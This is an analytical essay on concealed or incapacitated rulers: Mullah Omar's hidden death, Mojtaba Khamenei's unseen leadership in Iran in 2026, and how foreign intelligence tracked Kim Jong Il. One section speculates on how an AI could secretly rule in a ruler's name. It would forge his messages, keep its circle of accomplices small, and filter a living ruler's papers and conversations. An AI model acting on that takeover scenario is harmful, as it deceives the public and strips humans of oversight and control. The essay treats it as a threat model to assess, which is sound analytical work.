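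The movement mainly needed Omar for his name. *From Mullah Omar to Mansur* (Ruttig, 2015) argues that his religious title held together local fronts that otherwise fought largely as they liked. Ruttig, who met Omar in 2000 as a United Nations political officer, thought he sounded like a village mullah and had none of the charisma that the press ascribed to him. A few holiday messages a year were enough to sustain this kind of authority. Most heads of state have to settle budgets, appointments and quarrels between ministries every week, so the case probably overstates how long a government could manage on written messages alone.

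Ruttig thinks Mansour or his supporters wrote most of the statements. The last one, for the Eid holiday in July 2015, endorsed peace talks. Afghanistan's president, Ashraf Ghani, who had spent months trying to open negotiations, said he was encouraged by it. The Nation's *If the Taliban Reconquer Afghanistan, Does It Matter If Mullah Omar Died?* pointed out that the statement was softer than the line Omar had taken for many years. Mansour was open to talks, provided Pakistan did not control them. An analyst could treat a drift towards the views of whoever controls access to a ruler as a weak indicator that someone else is writing. It is weak because a living leader may also tire of a war or take his deputy's advice.

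### Eighteen months of disbelief

*Mullah Muhammad Omar's Life Ends With Little Clarity* (The New York Times, 2015) reports that an Afghan with links to senior Taliban told the Afghan intelligence service in the winter of 2014 that Omar was dead. The death became public about 18 months later. If the tip arrived in January, roughly nine months after Omar died, then about two-thirds of the concealment took place after the intelligence service had been told.

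American and European officials dismissed the tip about Omar's death as the latest of many rumours. That was defensible for a single report, because earlier rumours of his death had not been confirmed. The Afghans had trouble checking the tip because so few people had seen Omar that hardly anyone could say whether he was dead. They later intercepted two letters in which disaffected Taliban commanders mentioned his possible death, but nobody independently verified the letters.

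The Afghan service also tried a direct test by suggesting at a news conference in November 2014 that Omar was dead. Officials said afterwards that they had hoped to draw him out if he was alive. He did not appear, but he had not appeared in response to earlier rumours either. If a living Omar had a one in five chance of responding, his silence would multiply the odds that he was alive by only 0.8.

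A month later the head of the service still told reporters there was a lot of doubt, and that he was more confident Omar was in Karachi, Pakistan. In July 2015 the service claimed it had known of the death for a year and a half. Ruttig compares these statements and is understandably sceptical of the later one. Pakistani officials also contradicted one another. One said his agency had known since January 2014, while another called the reports speculation.

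Foreign governments had little reason to find out whether Omar was alive. Aboard the Democracy Train's *Afghan War's Convenient Myth*, a repost of a New York Times article, reports that officials who privately doubted that Omar mattered, or even that he was alive, kept treating him as the man in charge. Governments that wanted peace talks preferred an enemy with a clear hierarchy, which could choose negotiators and decide terms. James Dobbins, the American special representative to Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2013 and 2014, said that his colleagues had no hard evidence either way and assumed Omar might be alive. Asked why they hadn't looked harder, he replied, "What difference would it have made?" He explained that the Taliban was operating as a unified body in Omar's name regardless.

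Tayyeb Agha, who ran the Taliban's office in Qatar, repeatedly demanded to hear Mullah Omar's voice, according to *Taliban top negotiator calls it quits* (Khan, 2015). Some allied commanders defected, a few of them to Islamic State, citing growing evidence of Omar's death. When the death became public, Agha resigned and called the concealment a "historic mistake", according to RFE/RL's *Top Taliban Official Quits Amid Succession Questions*.

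Omar's death came to light after a splinter group, Fidai Mahaz, wrote on Facebook on 24 July 2015 that his grave was in Zabul. Ruttig had little faith in the group, which had claimed several assassinations but showed little sign of a presence on the ground, and he suspected that it spread information for others who wanted to stay hidden. But the post caused so much talk among the Taliban that Mansour began telling colleagues that Omar was dead. Diplomats started getting calls, and one Western official told The New York Times that by the eighth time he heard the story, it seemed pretty clear.

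These reports deserved more weight because senior Taliban were now confirming the death. Eight callers who had all read the same Facebook post would have provided little more evidence than one. But the reports established only that he had died, and an American official admitted that it could have happened two weeks or two years earlier.

The Afghan government announced Mullah Omar's death on 29 July 2015. The announcement came two days before a planned round of peace talks (MPR News, *Afghan government says Mullah Omar 'died in April 2013'*, 2015), which the parties then called off. The Taliban confirmed the death by the end of the month, and a succession struggle broke out at once.

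Where Omar hid and died is still disputed. The Afghan government said that he had died in Pakistan. Al Jazeera's *Mullah Omar and the art of hiding in plain sight* describes Afghan officials' disbelief at Dam's claim that he never left Afghanistan. If she is right, the Facebook post from a dubious splinter group was more accurate about where he died than the government's announcement.

The accounts also conflict over who started the leak. Officials told The New York Times that Yaqub and Manan had begun to suspect the truth because Mansour was keeping them away from Omar, and that their talk led to the original tip. Dam reports that both men had been to the grave. She relied heavily on a bodyguard whom Afghan intelligence was holding when she interviewed him, and the newspaper relied on anonymous officials. Both accounts could be partly right, since relatives who had agreed to keep the death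 secret might have found it safer to voice a suspicion than to admit what they knew.

### Why people stop keeping the secret

Hiding a ruler's death requires a small circle that controls access to the ruler. Zhao Gao ran the office that managed the emperor's carriages, and by mid-2013 Mansour was the only senior Taliban figure who claimed to be in touch with Omar. Everyone else had to rely on what these men told them.

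Members of the circle have a reason to keep quiet while the secret benefits them more than exposing it would. Manan had been promised a post. Zhao Gao and Li Si gained an emperor whom Zhao could dominate, though their partnership didn't last and Li Si was dead within two years. Members' interests can also change while the secret is being kept. Abdul Qayum Zakir kissed Mansour's hand at the meeting in 2013, but the Taliban removed him from a senior military post in 2014. There is no evidence that he talked, but by then he had less to lose. The two intercepted letters consisted largely of attacks on Mansour, so some of his rivals had already seen that they could use the leader's death to their advantage.

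A succession can end the secret even if nobody reveals it. Sokollu Mehmed Pasha could not secure the army's allegiance for Selim while the soldiers thought Suleiman was still alive. The Taliban postponed this problem because Mansour could govern as deputy without claiming Omar's title. That arrangement might have lasted for years if nobody had challenged him.

The more a ritual requires a ruler to appear in person, the more it helps reveal his death or incapacity. Uzbeks expected to see Karimov on Independence Day, so a presenter reading his words was a poor substitute. Omar's followers expected only a written message at Eid, and they received one, which could be issued without him.

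A simple formula shows why the size of the circle matters. Suppose that each person who knows the secret has the same yearly chance q of telling an outsider, independently of the others. The chance S that n people all keep quiet for t years is:

S = (1 − q)^(n × t)

According to Dam, roughly fifteen people knew of Omar's death in the first weeks. If each had a 5% chance of talking in any year (an invented figure), the chance that all fifteen would stay silent for 27 months would be about 18%. If only three people knew, it would be about 71%.

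The formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk, which can overstate or understate how well a large circle keeps a secret. Fifteen people who have just divided the offices among themselves may all have good reason to stay quiet, and a purge or a lost battle may give several of them a reason to talk in the same week. The formula also leaves out whether outsiders take notice of a leak. In Omar's case somebody did talk, but foreign governments ignored it.

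### How far this carries over to AI

An AI that wrote the ruler's messages would need no forgers or secretaries, so the group keeping the secret could be smaller than at any court. A doctor or a guard would have to know that the ruler was dead, but each might assume that another human had taken over. The guards might think the family was deciding, while the family thought the generals were. As long as the AI's messages supported both beliefs, no insider would know that the AI was in charge, so none could tell a foreign intelligence service.

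Insiders would also have less reason to talk under AI control. A rival who exposed Mansour could hope for his job. Disclosure benefits an insider only if somebody can take power afterwards, and under AI control there may be no human successor to join. An officer who exposed an AI that already had its own means of force could therefore hope to gain very little, and would be in danger as soon as he spoke.

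But the same fact could make exposure more tempting if the AI depended on soldiers who obeyed it only because they thought the ruler was giving the orders. An ambitious general would face no rival with relatives, followers and a claim to the throne, and he could bring down the arrangement by persuading enough officers that the ruler was dead. A human circle can at least offer him a share of power and be trusted to honour the deal. It is unclear whether an AI could make a similarly credible offer.

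An AI hiding a ruler's death would face some of the same pressures as Mansour, almost unchanged. People who had known the ruler would ask to see him or hear his voice, as Agha did, and guards and doctors would still have to deal with a body. Foreign governments might be just as willing to go along with the pretense if the orders were coherent and the border stayed peaceful.

Salazar's case is a more worrying guide to AI control than Omar's because Salazar was still alive. Suppose an AI controlled everything that a living ruler read and replaced his instructions before they reached anyone else. He could still wave at a parade, telephone a foreign president and pass a medical examination. These would be proof of life, meaning evidence that he was alive on a known date, but they would not show that he decided anything. The people around Salazar knew that he had lost power, and any of them could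 have told him. An AI that managed the ruler's correspondence by itself might need no accomplices, so no insider could gain by talking. Because the ruler would be alive, no vacancy would force a succession, and he would perform the rituals himself.

That arrangement would be fragile in a different way, because the ruler might give an order in person and then ask a general why nothing had happened. The AI would have to control his conversations as well as his papers, or else carry out enough of his wishes that he never noticed. In the second case, he would still have some real control, at least over the matters he was likely to check.

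### Concealments that nobody exposed

This list includes only concealments that someone eventually revealed, so it may understate how long concealments last. Suppose twenty courts hide a ruler's death. Ten keep the secret for an average of two months before a rival exposes it. The other ten keep it for two years, then announce the death as though it had just happened. Historians would know about only the first ten concealments, which lasted two months on average, while the average for all twenty would be 13 months.

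If Mansour had announced in July 2015 that Omar had died that week, foreign intelligence agencies would have had trouble disproving the date. Ruttig notes that the Taliban had already waited two years to announce the death of Mullah Obaidullah, the defence minister to whom Omar had handed power, who died in Pakistani detention in 2010. Franz-Michael Mellbin, the European Union's representative in Kabul, thought that without confirmation of Omar's death "this would have gone on until he was 110".

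An opposite bias makes the typical concealment look longer than it is. Writers remember vivid details such as carts of fish and messages from a dead man, and they have less reason to collect brief official delays, such as the two days before North Korea announced Kim Jong Il's death in 2011. In any event, five cases spread over more than two thousand years are too few to support an average.

Long concealments are more useful to an analyst than an average. Tibet's regent hid the Fifth Dalai Lama's death in 1682 for about fifteen years. Omar's death was hidden for 27 months in modern times, though almost nobody had seen him for over a decade. Five months of silence from a vanished ruler is much shorter than either. At the same invented 5% rate, a circle of fifteen would go five months without a leak about 73% of the time, and a circle of three about 94% of the time. The analyst should therefore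 be only slightly reassured that no insider has talked yet.

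## Iran since March 2026: an unseen ruler and the dispute over who decides

Hardly anyone has seen or heard Mojtaba Khamenei since he became Iran's supreme leader in March 2026. The office has final authority over war, foreign policy and the courts, but he has addressed Iranians only in writing. The United States and Israel have been at war or in an uneasy truce with Iran throughout, so their intelligence services have had strong reason to find out who gives the orders. By early December they had not settled the question, at least in public.

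Khamenei might be commanding from hiding. He might be too badly hurt to govern, with others deciding for him. Or he might be lucid but weak, and approve whatever the commanders of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, have already agreed on. Much of the evidence concerns only whether he is alive, and most of the rest fits at least two of these accounts.

### A leader chosen during the bombing

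The war began on 28 February with American and Israeli air strikes that killed Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989. *Iran's new supreme leader has severe and disfiguring wounds, sources say* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that the attack also wounded Khamenei's son Mojtaba and killed Mojtaba's wife. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chose Mojtaba to succeed his father.

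Senior Iranians told Reuters that the Guards had forced the choice of the new leader and saw him as a more pliable version of his father (*مصادر*, in Arabic, 10 March). One source thought the Guards might have the final say from now on even if he was well enough to take charge. The idea that the Guards decide in his name therefore doesn't depend on how badly he was hurt.

On 12 March, a television presenter read out Khamenei's first message, which said that the Strait of Hormuz should stay closed. The message was poor evidence that Khamenei was even alive, because Mullah Omar's followers had issued written statements in his name for two years after he died.

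Nowruz, the Persian new year, gave foreign agencies a better test on 20 March, because Khamenei's father had always marked it with an address. Khamenei's Telegram channel published only a written greeting and some photographs, and the CIA tried to work out whether the photographs were recent. Reuters evidently did not count them as new, since it was still reporting three weeks later that no photograph of him had appeared since the strike. President Masoud Pezeshkian released a video despite threats to his life. An American official called Khamenei's failure to do the same a big red flag, according to Axios' *The Mojtaba mystery* (2026).

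A senior Israeli official told Axios that there was no evidence Khamenei was the one giving orders. The two governments did have signs that he was alive, including attempts by Iranian officials to arrange meetings with him, which failed for security reasons. But officials might well also try to meet a leader who was too ill to decide anything, or one whose approval was a formality. Raz Zimmt, an Israeli analyst of Iran, pointed out that there was no evidence Khamenei *wasn't* functioning either.

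### Incapacitated in April, shaping strategy in May

On 7 April the British newspaper The Times reported on a memo, drawing on American and Israeli intelligence, that had been sent to Gulf allies. According to Kyiv Post's *Iran's Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei Incapacitated, Intel Memo Says*, the memo described Khamenei as being in severe condition in Qom and unable to take part in any decision. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that would help distinguish between the competing accounts of who decides, because if the memo was right, Khamenei was not in command that week. Who was in command could not be established from the memo, although analysts told The Times that it might be the Guards.

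Four days later Reuters published nearly the opposite. Three people close to Khamenei's inner circle told its reporters Hafezi and McDowall that he had serious wounds to his face and legs but was mentally sharp. Two of them said he joined meetings by audio and took part in major decisions on the war and on talks with Washington. Reuters could not verify any of this. One of the three expected pictures of Khamenei within a month or two, but none came. That source had either misjudged the security situation or overstated how much he knew about Khamenei.

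By the end of April, three more insiders, all familiar with the leadership's internal deliberations, had described a weaker Khamenei to Reuters. According to its report *Iran’s Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader’s Role* (2026), he mostly lends legitimacy to his generals' decisions. The Iranian analyst Arash Azizi thought that important deals probably passed through Khamenei but couldn't imagine him overruling the Supreme National Security Council, where commanders and senior politicians sit. If Azizi is right, Khamenei is close to a figurehead.

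A Pakistani official who followed the peace talks told Reuters that Tehran sometimes took two or three days to reply, and he inferred that it had no single command. The delay is weaker evidence than he supposed, because replies would be slow whether a committee had to debate them or negotiators could reach a sole ruler only through a messenger.

In May American intelligence agencies saw Khamenei as playing a critical role in war strategy alongside senior officials, and as probably helping to direct the negotiations, according to *Iran’s injured supreme leader out of public view but still shaping strategy*, a CNN report by Cohen, Bertrand and Sciutto. The agencies had still not visually confirmed where he was. One source thought he was fairly removed from decisions and could be reached only sporadically, while the Guards and the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, ran things from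 day to day. Another source familiar with the assessments saw no sign that he gave orders regularly, but no proof that he did not.

American politicians were less guarded. President Trump said in early June that Khamenei was "involved, absolutely", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of signs that he was engaging more (Williams 2026, *Is Iran's new supreme leader taking up the reins of power?*, AFP). Neither gave any evidence. By then about a dozen written statements had appeared in Khamenei's name, the latest for the anniversary of the death of Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic. Ali Khamenei had attended the anniversary ceremony every year, but his son stayed away and a cleric read out his statement.

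### Why did the assessments change?

No photograph or recording came out between the March doubts and the May assessment that could explain the shift. Part of it may only be that the March doubts were about whether he was giving orders, while the May assessment was about whether he was shaping strategy, which is a much easier test to meet. A convalescent who approved the broad terms of a peace proposal twice a month would be shaping strategy without giving orders. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group thought roughly this was happening, with the system using Khamenei to approve key decisions but not to run the talks.

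Khamenei may also have recovered. A man with severe burns could be incapable in the first week of April and giving advice by May. That would reconcile the memo with CNN's report, but it would hardly explain what Reuters heard four days after The Times published.

The agencies presumably also had secret evidence, which may have been better than anything they let reporters describe. But Cohen and colleagues report that American officials learned what they knew of Khamenei from people in communication with him, and that some analysts wondered whether officials in Tehran were claiming access to borrow his authority. If so, the agencies could have intercepted a growing number of confident references to the leader's wishes, all from the same two or three visitors, while his influence stayed the same or shrank.

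Sources disagreed about even basic facts of Khamenei's condition. His head of protocol acknowledged slight injuries to the foot and lower back and a piece of shrapnel behind the ear. CNN's American sources described bad burns to his face, arm, torso and leg, and a source familiar with US assessments told Reuters that he was believed to have lost a leg. Reuters' insiders said he was using audio links in April, whereas CNN's source said in May that he used no electronics and relied on couriers and visitors. He may have changed his habits, but it is at least as likely that some of these sources did not know.

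Foreign governments also kept changing their minds about who was in charge if Khamenei wasn't. American and Israeli intelligence regarded the security chief Ali Larijani as the de facto leader until Israel killed him in mid-March. Before the first peace talks, officials from at least one Gulf state told Vice President JD Vance that Ghalibaf had the authority to negotiate. Pakistani and Iranian sources told Reuters that Ahmad Vahidi, the commander of the Guards, was the central figure. Power may have moved between these men, or they may have shared it. Thomas Juneau, a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, described to AFP an "informal committee" of Guards commanders and a few senior politicians.

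Each party had reasons to prefer a particular answer about who was deciding in Iran. One of Israel's war aims was to prepare the ground for regime change, so a leaderless Iran suited its case. Washington wanted somebody who could sign an agreement. Iranian negotiators could use an absent leader as cover because, as Vaez told CNN's Mostafa Salem, he was in no position to contradict them. These motives don't prove that anyone slanted an assessment, but they are a reason to give less weight to what unnamed officials told reporters than to statements that put the speaker at some disadvantage.

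### What the president and the foreign minister admitted

Ali Khamenei's long-delayed funeral took place in July. Vahidi, who had been out of sight for months, sat beside the casket. AP (2026) described him as apparently one of a small clique in direct contact with the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. Mojtaba was absent from the main ceremonies. He did not issue even a written message, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026).

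The missing message is weak evidence about who was in charge, because the silence is odd in either case. Even if he could no longer write, anyone ruling in his name could have written a few lines about his dead father, and had every reason to do so.

Later that month, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that a committee of six had taken the urgent decisions in the talks with Washington without the full Supreme National Security Council. Vetogate's *وزير خارجية إيران يفجر مفاجأة* (2026) reports that he named himself, Pezeshkian, Ghalibaf and the council's secretary, Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr, but not the other two members. He said that the committee decided directly because the top leadership was sometimes hard to reach, and that he had never met Khamenei.

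Araghchi's account suggests that Khamenei was not closely directing the talks. It is compatible with Khamenei having delegated urgent business to six people while keeping the power to overturn what they did. Araghchi did not say whether Khamenei had ever tried to use that power.

Pezeshkian's accounts of his access changed from month to month. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* collects several of them from Reuters and CBS, and CNN reported his May account.

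| When | What Pezeshkian or state media reported |
|---|---|
| May | A meeting of two and a half hours, the first that any top official had reported |
| 21 July | Contact with Khamenei was increasing day by day |
| Late July | A meeting about military affairs, foreign exchange, energy and trade |
| Early August | Communication was "very difficult at the moment" |
| 27 September | Khamenei was completely healthy; they had met twice, most recently for over seven hours |

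These statements could all be true, since a president who could rarely reach his leader might well save up a seven-hour agenda. The admission of difficulty is the most believable, because it weakened Pezeshkian's authority, which came partly from appearing close to Khamenei. If Pezeshkian was telling the truth, the meetings are good evidence that Khamenei was alive and well enough to talk, but they don't show whether the Guards would have obeyed Khamenei if he had sided with the president.

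In August Khamenei's office also filled several senior posts. According to an AP report carried by PBS, the appointments of 11 and 12 August went to his longtime personal allies, including Mohsen Rezaei, who led the Guards in their early years. Khamenei would be expected to choose such men himself, so the appointments are some evidence that he was not incapacitated. They are weaker evidence against rule by the Guards, who might have picked the same men. An appointment that helped Khamenei at the Guards' expense would have been much better evidence of who was deciding.

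On 16 August, Perry (2026) reported in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* that Israeli officials now said Khamenei had survived but was badly wounded, and that former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures thought the Guards might dominate key decisions. Outside experts had largely stopped arguing about whether Khamenei was alive. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute in Washington thought the question was now whether Iran had a functioning supreme leader.

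Iranian officials answered that the leader was obviously in charge. One argued that continued public services, a unified foreign policy and coherent decisions proved it (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s Disfigured Supreme Leader Remains Invisible Six Months into an Existential War*, a reprint of a Reuters article of 28 August). But a competent committee would also produce coherent decisions.

### Footage promised and footage released

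The Jerusalem Post reported that on 9 August a deputy head of the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia, promised that the authorities would eventually release footage of Khamenei in the streets and with his commanders. On 24 August Iranian media released a short film of him at a meeting. A Reuters article of 28 August (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) ran a still from the film, captioned as undated archive footage from before he took office. If the caption is right, the film does not prove that he was alive at any time after the strike. Whoever released it wanted to show Iranians their leader but either had no recent footage or would not use it.

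On 31 October Khamenei's website reported that he had met the chief of staff, Ali Abdollahi, the head of the army and Vahidi. In the statement he ordered an immediate and "geographically unrestricted" response to any threat and told the armed forces to update their list of targets, according to AFP's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei orders 'geographically unrestricted' military response to threats* (2026). AFP called it the first reported meeting between them. In May, however, the semi-official agency Fars had described a meeting with Abdollahi alone, without giving its date, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's Supreme Leader Briefs Military Chief on 'New Guiding Measures'*.

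Gooya News' *تهدید «بدون محدودیت جغرافیایی»؛ روایت رسانه حکومتی از دیدار بی‌تصویر مجتبی خامنه‌ای* (2026) points out that no picture or sound from the October meeting came out. Abdollahi then repeated the instructions in public, almost word for word. His prompt agreement would be equally natural whether Khamenei gave the order or Abdollahi and his colleagues drafted it, because commanders seldom object to a wider target list. An order that the commanders disliked but carried out anyway would be much better evidence that Khamenei has real control. None of the officials and insiders who spoke to Reuters and CNN described such an order.

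The written message of 26 November is similar. It called on the Basij to expand its reach across Iranian society, which suited the Guards as much as it suited their leader.

Four days earlier, outlets close to the Guards had released a video that purported to show the Assembly of Experts choosing Khamenei in March. *Iran’s new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again* (Azarmehr, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the government, complains that three of the senior clerics on the platform barely move and that only about 30 members are visible, although 59 supposedly attended. It also raises the possibility that the video was made with AI. Even if the video is genuine, it shows only how Khamenei got his office, not what he has done since.

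Azarmehr also relays a story that the cleric Nasser Rafii told a gathering of loyalists. Rafii claimed that Farideddin Haddad Adel, the brother of Khamenei's late wife, had seen the leader days before, in perfect health and working 16 hours a day. He said Haddad Adel also had film of Khamenei at the burials of his wife and father, but the Supreme National Security Council had forbidden its release. The story is hearsay, but if the part about the council is true, a body that nominally answers to Khamenei decides whether Iranians may see him. He may have agreed to that for his own safety.

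Araghchi spoke about Khamenei again at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference, in remarks reported on 5 December. He said he had still not met Khamenei since the war began and indicated that they had not spoken by phone either, according to Magid, in *Iranian FM Araghchi says he still hasn’t met with Khamenei*. He said there were other ways to communicate. Fakti.bg's *Araghchi* quotes him as adding that it did not matter, because "we have a leader who fully controls everything".

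Foreign Minister Araghchi negotiates with the United States but admits he has never met or telephoned Khamenei. This is only modestly more likely if a committee decides than if Khamenei does, because a leader in hiding might see almost nobody. The admission casts more doubt on Araghchi's assurance that Khamenei controls everything. He can't know this first-hand, so his assurance is only as reliable as the people who carry the messages.

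### Reasons to hide

Khamenei might have stayed out of sight for all nine months even if he were healthy and in full command, because he has good reason to hide. Israel killed his father, Larijani and many others, and has made clear that he is now its top target. Israeli officials told Axios in March that Iran's leaders were moving between safe houses and avoiding digital communications. An uneasy ceasefire has held since April, but in late October Gooya News cited an American broadcaster's report that Washington had warned its Gulf allies of possible new strikes after the November elections.

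A second innocent explanation, which Zimmt suggested in March, is that Khamenei might be avoiding video to hide how badly he was wounded. Khamenei also disliked publicity before the war, when he worked behind the scenes as his father's chief aide.

Neither reason explains the lack of a voice recording very well. A recording wouldn't show his face, and it could leave his hiding place by the same courier as his written messages. His guards may worry that foreign analysts would learn something from background noise, or that he would sound ill. Still, his silence has hurt the government even among its supporters. A member of the Basij in Qom who believed that Khamenei was making the key decisions told Reuters that supporters needed to hear his voice.

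An example with invented numbers shows how much the silence should count as evidence of incapacity. Suppose a leader fit to command has an 80% chance of sending no recording on a major public occasion, for fear of an air strike, and an incapacitated leader can never send one. One missed occasion then multiplies the odds of incapacity by 1.25. If the absences at Nowruz, the June anniversary and the July funeral were independent, together they would multiply the odds by almost 2. But if his security staff have banned all recordings, the second and third absences add no evidence and the figure stays at 1.25.

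Most of the testimony fits the view that Khamenei is alive, approves some large decisions, and leaves the rest to commanders and politicians whom he probably couldn't overrule. This is a judgement of likelihood, and one well-attested case of him overruling them would overturn it.

### Where AI came in

So far in this case, AI has been used to make images of the ruler, some of them released by the government itself rather than by pranksters or foreign enemies. Salem, in *Iran’s new supreme leader is nowhere to be seen*, reported for CNN in April that the regime had used AI-generated videos to show Khamenei delivering messages, and that these fuelled speculation that he was incapacitated or abroad. The Times had also reported that state television broadcast such a video.

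A fabricated video is weak evidence that its subject can't appear, because a ruler hiding from air strikes might also prefer it to a real recording. The greater harm is that viewers who remember the fakes will doubt any genuine recording that follows, as some already doubt the November video. Khamenei may therefore have lost one of the easier ways to prove that he is well.

The dispute is about which humans make the decisions in Tehran, and nobody in it has suggested that an AI does. Even so, Iran matches two of the three observations in the earlier worked example, the written messages and the shrinking group of officials. Applying that example's invented figures to Iran would give a probability of AI control of about 10.7%, which is absurd.

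The mistake would be to assume that a ruler in command, or a human circle, would shut officials out only 10% of the time. Any government whose enemies have killed its leader and his security chief would shrink its inner circle and stop making telephone calls. If war makes both observations 90% likely under all five explanations, the probability of AI control stays at its initial 1.5%. An analyst who took her figures from peacetime dictatorships would raise a false alarm over Iran, and probably over any other secretive state under attack.

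## What foreign intelligence has found and missed in North Korea

North Korea offers a better test of foreign intelligence than Khamenei does, because nobody can yet tell whether the assessments of him were right. South Korea and the United States have watched North Korea for decades, and later events or witnesses have settled some of the questions their intelligence services tried to answer.

Kim Jong Il, who had ruled since 1994, died of a heart attack on his train at 8:30 on the morning of Saturday, 17 December 2011, according to North Korean state media. The South Korean government learned of his death when the North announced it at noon on Monday. Lee's *Seoul admits intelligence failure* reports that the defence minister and Won Sei-hoon, head of the National Intelligence Service (NIS), the South's main spy agency, both admitted this to lawmakers. The movements of other senior officials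 support their account. President Lee Myung-bak flew to Japan about four hours after the death and was celebrating his birthday on the Monday. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was making a routine visit to a base 600 metres from the border, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *In death, a clueless government*.

### Fifty-one hours

The New York Times pointed out that a service intercepting North Korean telephone calls might have hoped to hear officials panicking. But Won told lawmakers that only a few leaders seemed to have known. If they talked about it in person, there were no calls to intercept.

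The armed forces kept to their timetable rather than gathering around the train, where satellites might have seen them. They test-fired short-range missiles on Monday morning and cancelled an afternoon test only after the announcement, apparently because the troops had not known that their leader was dead. The army of a state built around one man had carried on for two days without him, and an analyst who took Monday's launch as a sign that he was in command would have been wrong.

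A human source would have had to be one of those few leaders, or close to one. A former CIA official told The New York Times that the agency's worst weakness was its failure to penetrate the leadership. Its defectors' information was often out of date, and its mid-level sources often didn't know what was happening in the inner circle.

Publicly available material included clues to Kim's death as well as reports that may have misled observers. On the Saturday, state media published reports of his visit to a refurbished department store, which apparently helped to hide the death (Snyder (2011), in *Kim Jong-il in Death as in Life*). At 10 a.m. on Monday, they announced a special broadcast for noon. North Korea had done this only twice before, in 1972 and in 1994, when it announced the death of Kim's father, Kim Il Sung. Officials in the South Korean president's office expected news of a deal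 to suspend the uranium programme in return for aid. At 11:40, the North Korea Intellectual Society, a think tank run by defectors, posted a prediction that Kim was dead. Its members had noticed that the presenter sounded as sorrowful as in 1994 and that every programme that morning was about Kim's life.

The defectors' knowledge of state television was years old, but its conventions hadn't changed. But that knowledge gave them a lead of only twenty minutes, and only because the state had already decided to announce the death.

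Won then disputed the official story, saying that satellite images and other intelligence showed Kim's train standing in Pyongyang from Friday to Sunday, so Kim could not have died while travelling (Park, 2011, *Suspicions linger over dictator's death*). The Defence Ministry supported him. An opposition legislator, Choi Jae-sung, asked the NIS for its evidence and got no answer (Naharnet, *S. Korean Spy Chief under Fire over Kim's Death*). *South Korea questions story of Kim Jong Il's death* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reports a widespread suspicion in Seoul that intelligence officials were covering up their own failure.

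The Kims reportedly have several almost identical trains (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018), so one parked train doesn't show where the others were. An overhead picture also wouldn't show who was on board. Daily NK, a news site that covers the North, describes the family's private station in Pyongyang as having an enclosed platform and an underground passage to the residence. If Won was right, the NIS had pictures of Kim's train all weekend and still didn't know that Kim was dead.

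Whether China knew before Monday is also unclear. Accounts conflict over what Won told the closed committee. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes him as seeing signs that Beijing had known earlier, while the lawmaker who chaired the meeting said Won had described China as being in a similar position to everyone else. According to Reuters, an unnamed source told the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo that China's ambassador in Pyongyang had reported the death the day it happened. Japan's Asahi newspaper said Pyongyang had informed Beijing on the Sunday.

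Two months later, *NK kept China in the dark on death of leader* (Lee, 2012) cited two sources from different countries who contradicted both newspapers. Both said China had not known, and one added that China had asked Seoul to help vet the announcement. They also said diplomats had compared notes afterwards and found that nobody had been told. This evidence is slightly better than the newspapers', but an embassy with a well-placed informant in Pyongyang would have been unlikely to admit it to the others.

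### The stroke

The NIS had done much better three years earlier. On 9 September 2008 Kim Jong Il missed a parade for the state's 60th anniversary. The next day the agency told lawmakers that he had suffered a stroke or a cerebral haemorrhage and was recovering.

South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) had known since mid-August that Kim Jong Il's health had worsened, according to *North Korean Leader Under Microscope* (Ha, 2008). When Kim stopped appearing in public, the NIS alerted its agents in Beijing and in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border, and questioned businesspeople who had been to the North. It also asked for American satellite images, but the human sources were more useful. They reported that teams of Chinese and French doctors had gone to Pyongyang, and the agency reportedly confirmed this through Chinese contacts.

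One of the doctors, the Paris neurosurgeon François-Xavier Roux, later said that he found Kim in a coma and in danger of dying in August 2008, and that Kim was conscious and speaking before Roux went home in September (CBS News' *Kim Jong Il's doctor opens up on '08 stroke* (2011)). The NIS was therefore right about the stroke and the recovery.

The agency was apparently wrong about the treatment. It had told lawmakers that Kim had undergone surgery, and American officials later said the same, but Roux told Le Figaro that there had been no operation (Lawrence Journal-World's *French doctor says Kim did have stroke*). The American agreement may have added little evidence, since in September the Americans had no independent confirmation that Kim was even ill. A South Korean official also said that Kim could now brush his own teeth (Taipei Times (2008)), but a source who knew that should also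 have known whether surgeons had operated.

The stroke was easier to discover than the death because Kim needed foreign doctors for weeks, and they had to travel to North Korea. His death on a Saturday morning required no such travel. AsiaNews (2008), citing Japanese television, reported that Roux at first denied making another trip that autumn, then admitted it after seeing footage of himself at Beijing airport boarding a flight to Pyongyang.

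### Buildings, seen from above

Buildings should be the easiest things to assess by satellite, and sometimes they are. By April 1984 the CIA had worked out that a reactor under construction at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, could produce significant quantities of plutonium for weapons, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher 2019). Froscher worked on North Korea at the CIA until 2006.

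On 12 November 2010 the North Koreans showed two projects at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The first was a pit for a new reactor, which analysts had already identified in overhead images. The second was a uranium enrichment plant with 2,000 centrifuges, inside a building that Hecker had visited in February 2008, when it was a workshop for fuel rods. His hosts said they had started work on the plant in April 2009.

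North Korea gutted a building at its Yongbyon nuclear complex and filled it with centrifuges in about 19 months, while satellites regularly monitored the site. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) reports that the plant far exceeded Hecker's own estimates and those of most other analysts, and warns that a second one elsewhere would be difficult to detect.

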